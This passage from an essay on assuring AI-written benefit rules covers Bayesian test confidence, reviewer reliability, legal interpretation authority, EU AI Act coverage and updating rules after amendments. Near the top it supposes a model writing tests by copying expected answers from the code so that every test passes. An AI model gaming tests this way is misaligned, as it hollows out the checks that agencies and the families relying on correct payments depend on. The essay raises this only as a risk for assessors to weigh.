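Adding a successful check to another can have the same effect. In a second example, confidence starts at 80%. It rises to 99.96% after 10,006 passing tests, or to 96.6% after a successful verification. After both, it is 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests lowers confidence. The assessor thinks that the program has only about a 1% chance of being perfect, and that an imperfect program would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. A successful verification therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong, from 0.03% to nearly 4%.

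Littlewood and Wright searched for these examples by computer and don't claim that real assessors hold such beliefs. Some of the numbers are odd, and the pessimistic assumptions probably strengthen the effect. If the claim is that the program never fails, passing tests can't lower confidence in that claim, because in their model a perfect program passes every test. A successful verification still might lower it, because the model allows verification to reject a perfect program.

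A milder version could occur with AI-written tests. Suppose a new rule set has an 80% chance of containing a fault, and sound tests would catch the fault 90% of the time. Suppose also a 10% chance that the model copied the expected answers from the code, in which case every test passes. If every test does pass, the chance that the answers were copied rises from 10% to 28%. The chance of a fault still falls, from 80% to 43%, but it would have fallen to 29% if the assessor had been sure the tests were sound.

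Having an expert work out a sample of the expected answers from the law would be more informative than planting faults in the code. Tests whose answers were copied from the code also fail when somebody changes it, so planted faults wouldn't show whether the answers are copies.

### When an assessor has few firm beliefs

Littlewood and Wright's model needs eleven numbers to describe what the assessor believes before seeing any results, and few officials could defend all of them. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, and the method calculates the least favourable result consistent with those beliefs.

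This caution can require many more passing tests. The figure of 4,602 came from a uniform prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: at most one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Within each range, they assume whatever is worst for the claim.

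With the full uniform prior, we need 4,602 passes to claim with about 99% probability that the next 46 cases will all be right. We need 46,861 with the conservative method, which uses only the three probabilities. At ten minutes for each expected answer, the work would grow from 19 weeks to almost four years. If one test fails, the total number of tests needed rises to 9,229 with the uniform prior and 52,320 with the conservative method.

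A single firm belief can make a large difference. Suppose an assessor gives household support an even chance of having no faults at all, and refuses to guess how bad the rules are otherwise. If *q* is the failure rate of faulty rules, then after 51 passes the probability that the next case is right is

(0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*)<sup>52</sup>) / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*)<sup>51</sup>)

The least favourable value of *q* is about 2.5%, because a much higher rate would almost certainly have shown up in the 51 tests and a much lower one would do little harm. Even at 2.5%, the next case has about a 99.5% chance of being right.

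The same 51 passes guarantee a probability of only 56% that the next 1,000 cases will all be right, barely above the even chance that the assessor started with. If one of the 51 had failed, the guaranteed probability would be zero, even for the next case alone. A failure proves that the rules have a fault, and the assessor has only stated a belief about whether the rules are fault-free. To get any guarantee after a failure, the assessor would also need a justified belief about how reliable the rules are if they have faults.

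The even chance needs support, perhaps from a record of how often similar rule sets by the same model turned out to have no faults. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a worst case applies only to one particular claim. The least favourable beliefs for a claim about the next 46 cases may differ from those for a claim about an upper limit on the failure rate, so an agency has to repeat the calculation for each claim it makes.

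All of these results assume that the test cases are independent. Twelve monthly claims from one family with a steady income are close to one test repeated twelve times, so counting them as twelve tests would make the result look much stronger than it is.

### The dispute over numbers

Some safety researchers doubt that anyone should turn such judgements into percentages. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They found examples in which nine of the methods gave implausible results. Two of the other three had no worked example to reproduce.

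One method gave a score of 0.801 to an argument that a system was safe from 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway replaced the strong evidence that the system was safe from one hazard with strong evidence that it was not, the score fell only to 0.765, because the evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. They then merged 19 of those hazards into one, and the score fell to 0.079, although neither the system nor its testing had changed. With another method, an assessor who was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete got 89.5% confidence in safety. Lowering the 85% to 0.1% reduced the confidence in safety only to 86.4%.

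Masking a weak link would be just as dangerous in household support. If only 5% confidence in the facts is justified and the other links stay at 95%, 90% and 99%, the average is 72%, but multiplying them gives 4%.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results. They calculate confidence only after reviewers have accepted every step of the argument as sound, so the reviewers would already have rejected an argument with one hopeless part. They also multiply by the confidence that certain conditions hold, such as the list of hazards being complete. In the hazard list example, 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5% confidence in safety, and 0.1% gives 0.09%.

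Their answer on splitting claims is weaker. Two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if someone divides the first into ten claims of 95% each, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because smaller claims would normally rest on less evidence and so deserve less confidence. Their formula for partitioned claims already provides a better safeguard, since the average stays at 72.5% if the ten claims together keep the weight of the original.

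Graydon and Holloway found no strong evidence that any of the methods produces trustworthy confidence figures, and no reliable source for the numbers that go into them. They warn that people may trust a precise-looking percentage more than a verbal judgement based on the same knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their rules behave sensibly in examples, but they don't answer this objection, because they don't test whether claims held with 90% confidence turn out to be true nine times in ten. They present the numbers as a supplement to reviewing the argument, useful for comparing options and deciding where to focus effort.

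That more limited use is reasonable for AI-written rules. The invented 76% for household support would be a poor basis for approving the programme. But the calculation behind it shows that the reading and the facts contribute far more doubt than the encoding, even if each estimate is off by a few points. An assessor can test such a conclusion by changing the least certain numbers, above all the chance of a shared misreading. If a plausible change reverses the conclusion, the agency needs more evidence about that number before it relies on the total.

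Graydon and Holloway suggest ways to test whether confidence figures mean anything. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument, and systems with higher confidence should later have fewer accidents. The second test is difficult for aircraft and reactors because accidents are rare. A benefit agency makes thousands of decisions a month and can check a random sample of them, so within a few years it could compare its assessors' confidence with how often they were right.

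## Approving the rules and keeping the evidence current

An official can approve the household support rules only for a particular version and particular kinds of case, because the evidence covers only those. The approval should begin with a claim specific enough to be proved false, such as "For months from July 2026, version 12 gives the amount that the source text requires, for households without lodgers whose income comes from monthly payslips." It should also state what staff may do with the results, since the same mistake can be trivial in one use and disastrous in another.

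### How much confidence each use needs

The agency might put the rules on its website as a screening tool that suggests people apply. A wrong suggestion wastes an hour of someone's time on a form, and a caseworker then refuses the claim. If the same rules stop payments automatically, a family can lose its rent money, and repaying it three months later won't undo an eviction. The screening tool does so little harm only if it never tells people that they don't qualify, because some would believe it and never apply, and nobody would review their cases.

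A rough calculation turns the harm of an error into a required level of confidence. Let *p* be the chance that a result is right, *h* the harm if staff act on a wrong one, and *r* the cost of having a caseworker check it first. If the caseworker always finds the right answer, acting without a check is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *h* < *r*, which means *p* > 1 − *r*/*h*

The table uses invented costs and assumes that a check costs $20.

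| Use | What happens after an error | Harm | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest applying | A caseworker refuses the claim | $25 | 20% |
| Set a new award | The agency corrects it the next month | $400 | 95% |
| Stop a payment | Back pay may come too late for the rent | $4,000 | 99.5% |

An agency would want its suggestions to be right far more than 20% of the time, or people would start ignoring them. But the gap between suggesting and stopping is so wide that it would remain even if the costs changed a lot.

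The formula counts errors one household at a time, but a misreading affects many households at once. If there is a 5% chance that the rules are based on a misreading of the limit, and this would do $400 of harm a month to each of 1,000 households, the expected harm is $20,000 a month. Two days of a lawyer's time would cost much less and do more good than checking individual cases, because caseworkers who follow the same guidance could repeat the misreading in all 1,000 cases.

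The 76% from the invented assessment is high enough for the screening tool but too low for setting awards. To raise it, the agency should strengthen the weakest links, the reading and the facts.

If the confidence is high enough for the intended use, the official can approve the rules until a set date. If it is high enough only for some households, or only for a less harmful use, the official can restrict the approval, perhaps by sending every claim with a lodger to a caseworker. A repairable fault, such as the missing floor at zero, is a reason to send the rules back. The official should refuse the rules when no change to them would help, as with Robodebt's averaging, which had no basis in law.

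### Running new rules beside existing decisions

The agency can first run the new rules on live claims while the existing process still sets the payments. Staff then investigate each difference between the two results. The new rules or the old decision may be wrong, the two may have used different facts, or the law may be unclear.

A parallel run can expose rare faults that random samples miss. If the "over 60" fault affects one in 2,000 households in a programme of 100,000, and the existing process treats those households correctly, the run would produce about 50 differences in the first month, all in households whose oldest member is exactly 60.

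If the old process and the new rules share a fault, comparing their results will not reveal it. A lawyer should therefore also check some of the cases on which the two agree.

Past outcomes can serve the same purpose. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) encoded the Korean rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, then compared the results with 10,901 statements from listed companies' annual reports. Agreement rose from 83–86% to 89–90% when Bae added a transitional provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. The provision was outside the main text of the statute, so tests written from that text alone would have missed the omission. Some of the remaining disagreements may be the companies' mistakes, because the records contain what companies reported, not what the law required.

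After launch, the agency should keep checking a random sample of live decisions. It should also check additional refusals and stopped payments, because errors there do the most harm. Complaints are a poor substitute for these checks because overpaid people have little reason to complain.

The agency should also decide in advance what result would suspend the approval. Suppose the approval assumes that at most 1% of decisions are wrong, and staff check 300 randomly chosen decisions a month. If the error rate were 1%, staff would find eight or more errors in only about one month in a hundred, so eight would be a reasonable trigger. A single error can justify an immediate repair if it comes from a fault in the rules.

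### Reasons and appeals

A household that loses its support needs to know which facts the agency used, which clause it applied and how to correct a mistake. The agency should explain this before payments stop and allow time to reply. An agency that keeps paying during an appeal will lose some money, but its errors will be much easier to reverse.

The person who hears the appeal must be able to reach a different decision from the program's, because running the same program again will give the same answer. When an appeal succeeds, staff should look for every other household with the same problem, since a fixed rule repeats its error in similar cases.

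According to News.at's *Law as Code* (2026), the sponsors of two rival Austrian motions on publishing laws as code agree on several principles, including effective remedies against automated decisions. One motion, put to the lower house on October 15, asks the government to study the idea and suggest pilot projects. Its sponsors also want people to keep making discretionary decisions. A committee rejected the other motion, from the Greens, which called for a full strategy that included statutory protection against automated decisions.

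### What a reviewer's approval is worth

Agencies often rely on a person to approve what the AI model wrote, but reviewers can miss a lot, as the law students and Wiles did with faulty code. Neither example is large enough to show how often trained reviewers would catch errors.

Reports from US agencies show that staff catch some errors made by AI tools. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a housing department employee who noticed that an AI tool had misread a statute and wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond it. It also describes a contract-review tool at the Department of Veterans Affairs that valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The department cancelled at least two dozen contracts because of the tool's output. Neither tool wrote rules, and these anecdotes include only errors that somebody eventually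 noticed.

An agency can measure its own reviewers by giving them a mix of correct rule sets and copies with planted faults. Suppose a new rule set has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and a reviewer catches 60% of faults and never rejects correct rules. The chance of a fault after the reviewer approves the rules is

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80) ≈ 9%

With a reviewer who catches 90%, it would be 2.4%. If the reviewer's detection rate is unknown, their signature can't support either figure. Testing with planted faults may also overstate that rate, because real misreadings include ones that the reviewer would make too.

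### Who may settle a reading

Reviewers can reject a reading that contradicts the law, but they have no authority to choose between two readings that both fit. The legislature can settle the matter by amending the text. An agency can do so in guidance or a regulation if the law gives it that power, and a court can overrule the agency. Neither the AI model that wrote the rules nor a programmer or software supplier has the authority to choose. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes pairing legal provisions with executable clauses. Parliament would still enact each provision, courts would still interpret it, and the code would have only the authority that the legislation gave it.

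One question about the Korean rules has stayed open for a long time. After March 2018, companies that had kept their old status either received a further three-year grace period or lost the status at once, depending on how the rules are read. The two readings gave different answers for 189 of the company reports, and 130 of those (69%) matched the reading Bae had chosen. Bae doesn't treat this as settling the law, and a court could still prefer the other reading. A government ministry publishes interpretations of the rules that officials generally follow, but these interpretations don't bind the courts.

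Even a high court's interpretation of a law may not last. Korea's Supreme Court held that an old tax provision remained in force after the act was completely rewritten, but in 2012 the Constitutional Court found that interpretation unconstitutional.

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applies Italy's ambiguous electoral law to data from the 2022 general election. Different deputies win seats under competing readings of the law, and one reading reproduces the official result. A programmer who picked a reading without asking would have helped decide who entered parliament.

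For household support, the agency should record who decided whether lodgers count as household members, when, and in which document. If a court later disagrees, the agency has to change the code and reopen the refusals that depended on the old reading.

### Official code and its critics

Each agency and software company translates the same law into code separately, which duplicates work and produces inconsistent results. In July 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a consultation on an alternative it calls Law as Code. The state would authorise an executable version of the law in force and share it with agencies, courts, businesses and AI systems.

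Under the proposal, the legal text would remain the binding source. The code would not change the law, affect its interpretation or decide individual cases, and it would label discretionary parts instead of turning them into fixed rules. This is clearer than in 2020, when the OECD's public-sector innovation observatory (OPSI) still described the legal status of such code as unresolved.

Official code could still influence interpretation. If every office ran it, its treatment of lodgers would apply to everyone until somebody appealed. There would also be no separately written programs to compare, and such comparisons can expose a misreading. A state that adopts the proposal should commission a second encoding, if only for testing.

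Critics object to more than the risk of mistakes. Basaran and Kohlhase warn that law as code can undermine the courts and ignore unforeseen situations, a danger they call "governance by computer scientists". They also expect responsibility to shift from public bodies to private companies in unclear ways. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* argues that coding a rule means coding an interpretation of it, and that overly rigid interpretations would threaten people's freedoms. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, objects to treating legal rules as mere instructions for compliance.

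Wiles, who supports executable law, accepts that some vagueness is deliberate. Words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" leave room for context and changing social norms, so replacing them with a formula would change the law. He would encode areas such as tax and financial regulation and leave out constitutional interpretation.

The critics are right about terms that call for judgement, but their case is weaker for amounts, because a computer can subtract 30% of income above $1,000 without taking discretion away from an official.

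### Whether the EU AI Act covers rules that an AI wrote

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It is unclear whether a fixed rule set that a model wrote counts as an "AI system" under the Act.

The Act's definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12, an explanatory passage, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". A system that uses rules written by a model doesn't clearly qualify for that exclusion, but it must still meet the definition before the Act applies.

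Parts of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) support treating rules written by AI as an AI system. Under the guidelines, inference can take place during the building stage, and features present then may be absent later. The guidelines exclude basic data processing if it involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage of the system's life. Using a model to turn a statute into code arguably involves reasoning during the building stage.

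On the other hand, the finished program only compares, adds and multiplies. A person could have typed the same code, and the model could count as a separate tool, like a compiler. The guidelines exclude programs with fixed "human-programmed rules" from the definition, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that some automated decision-making systems fall outside the Act. Human editing also complicates the question, because it is unclear whether someone who approves a model's rule has "defined" it.

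The 2025 guidelines aren't binding and don't discuss rules written by an AI. They count some expert systems as AI even though people wrote the rules. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), the guidelines repeat and magnify the recital's contradictions. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer. Until it does, the word "solely" and the attention to the building stage make coverage plausible enough that an agency should plan for the high-risk duties. A system that also uses a model to read applicants' payslips contains AI regardless of who wrote the rules, although the Act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

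Using an AI system only to give advice may not avoid those duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that evaluates eligibility as high-risk even if it never grants or refuses anything. Their example is a chatbot that answers a caseworker's legal questions about a particular claim. A public agency's screening tool could therefore be legally high-risk even though a wrong suggestion would do little harm. Tax relief falls outside this category, so the draft would treat a tax calculator differently.

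*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for benefit systems and other uses on the Act's high-risk list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

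### What makes old evidence stale

Each kind of change weakens different evidence, so an agency doesn't always have to start again.

| Event | Evidence it weakens | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature amends the source text | Readings, expected answers and invariants that rely on the old wording | Every clause that uses the changed words, then all tests and proofs |
| A court or agency settles a reading | Code and tests that used another reading | The affected rules, and past decisions that relied on them |
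| A provision starts or expires | Tests for the earlier period | Cases just before and just after the date |
| A database changes | Fact records, and tests that start from the raw data | The meaning, period and unit of each field |
| A model regenerates the rules | Tests, proofs and reviews of the old code | Everything about the encoding, plus a solver comparison of the two versions |
| A new group of people applies | Error rates from earlier random samples | New random cases from that group |

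Proofs about the rules still hold after the database changes or a new group of applicants arrives, as long as the new cases stay within the range of values the proofs assumed. But they can't show whether the database now supplies yearly income instead of monthly income.

Law can go out of date while its wording stays the same, so watching for amendments isn't enough. Ho and colleagues list court decisions, later laws and changes in practice among the causes, and point out that no institution has the job of finding and removing dead provisions. The US Code alone has about 33 million words. According to Bae, the Korean transitional provision that expired in March 2018 is still printed at the foot of the current decree.

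A program that always uses the newest document may also apply next year's figures too early, because the US tax agency publishes many of a year's amounts in the previous autumn. In Bae's comparison, using the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half the returns.

AI models can help update the text, but someone should check the result against the amendment. Bae cites a 2025 study in which models merged changes into German statutes exactly right only about half the time.

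### Raising the limit to $2,100

Suppose that, effective January 1, 2027, an amendment replaces $2,000 with $2,100 in the household support text and changes nothing else. The limit rises by $100 for households of every size, but few payments change.

| Household, everyone under 60 | Countable income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Above $2,000, up to $2,100 | Refused | $270 to just under $300 |
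| Two people | Above $2,500, up to $2,600 | Refused | $120 to just under $150 |
| Three or more people | Up to $100 above their old limit | Refused | Qualifies, but receives $0 |

A programmer changes the number and reruns the eight threshold tests, which all pass. They would also have passed if the programmer had forgotten the change, because none of the eight cases falls in the affected ranges. The suite needs new cases on each side of the new limits. A single 40-year-old should get $270 with an income of $2,100 and nothing with $2,101. A couple in their forties should get $120 with $2,600 and nothing with $2,601. The couple's cases would reveal the error if the programmer had stored the limits in a list and updated only the first one.

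The suite also needs cases on each side of the date. A single 40-year-old with $2,050 should be refused for December and get $285 for January, even if the agency decides both claims in February. The old limit therefore has to stay in the system for late claims. The household support text favours this reading because it ties support to income in a particular month. Other laws work differently. When Korea raised its company size limits in 2025, none of the 44 companies between the old and new limits changed status in their next annual report. Bae explains that earlier facts fix a company's status for a year.

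The five main invariants don't mention the limit, so the agency can prove them again without rewriting them. The extra invariant that caught fault 2, "a single person under 60 with more than $2,000 receives nothing", is now false. The reviewer has to change the amount to $2,100, or correct code will fail the check.

A solver can then search for households that get different results under versions 12 and 13 of the rules. It should find every household in the table and no others. A difference outside the table means the programmer changed something by accident, and a missing one means the change is incomplete. If the differences match the table, the earlier tests and live samples still count for all the other households. Once fresh cases from the affected ranges have also passed, the official can approve version 13 for months from January 2027.

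People with an income of $2,050 whom the agency refused in the autumn may not know that they now qualify. Staff can search recent refusals for incomes in the first two rows of the table and invite those households to reapply.
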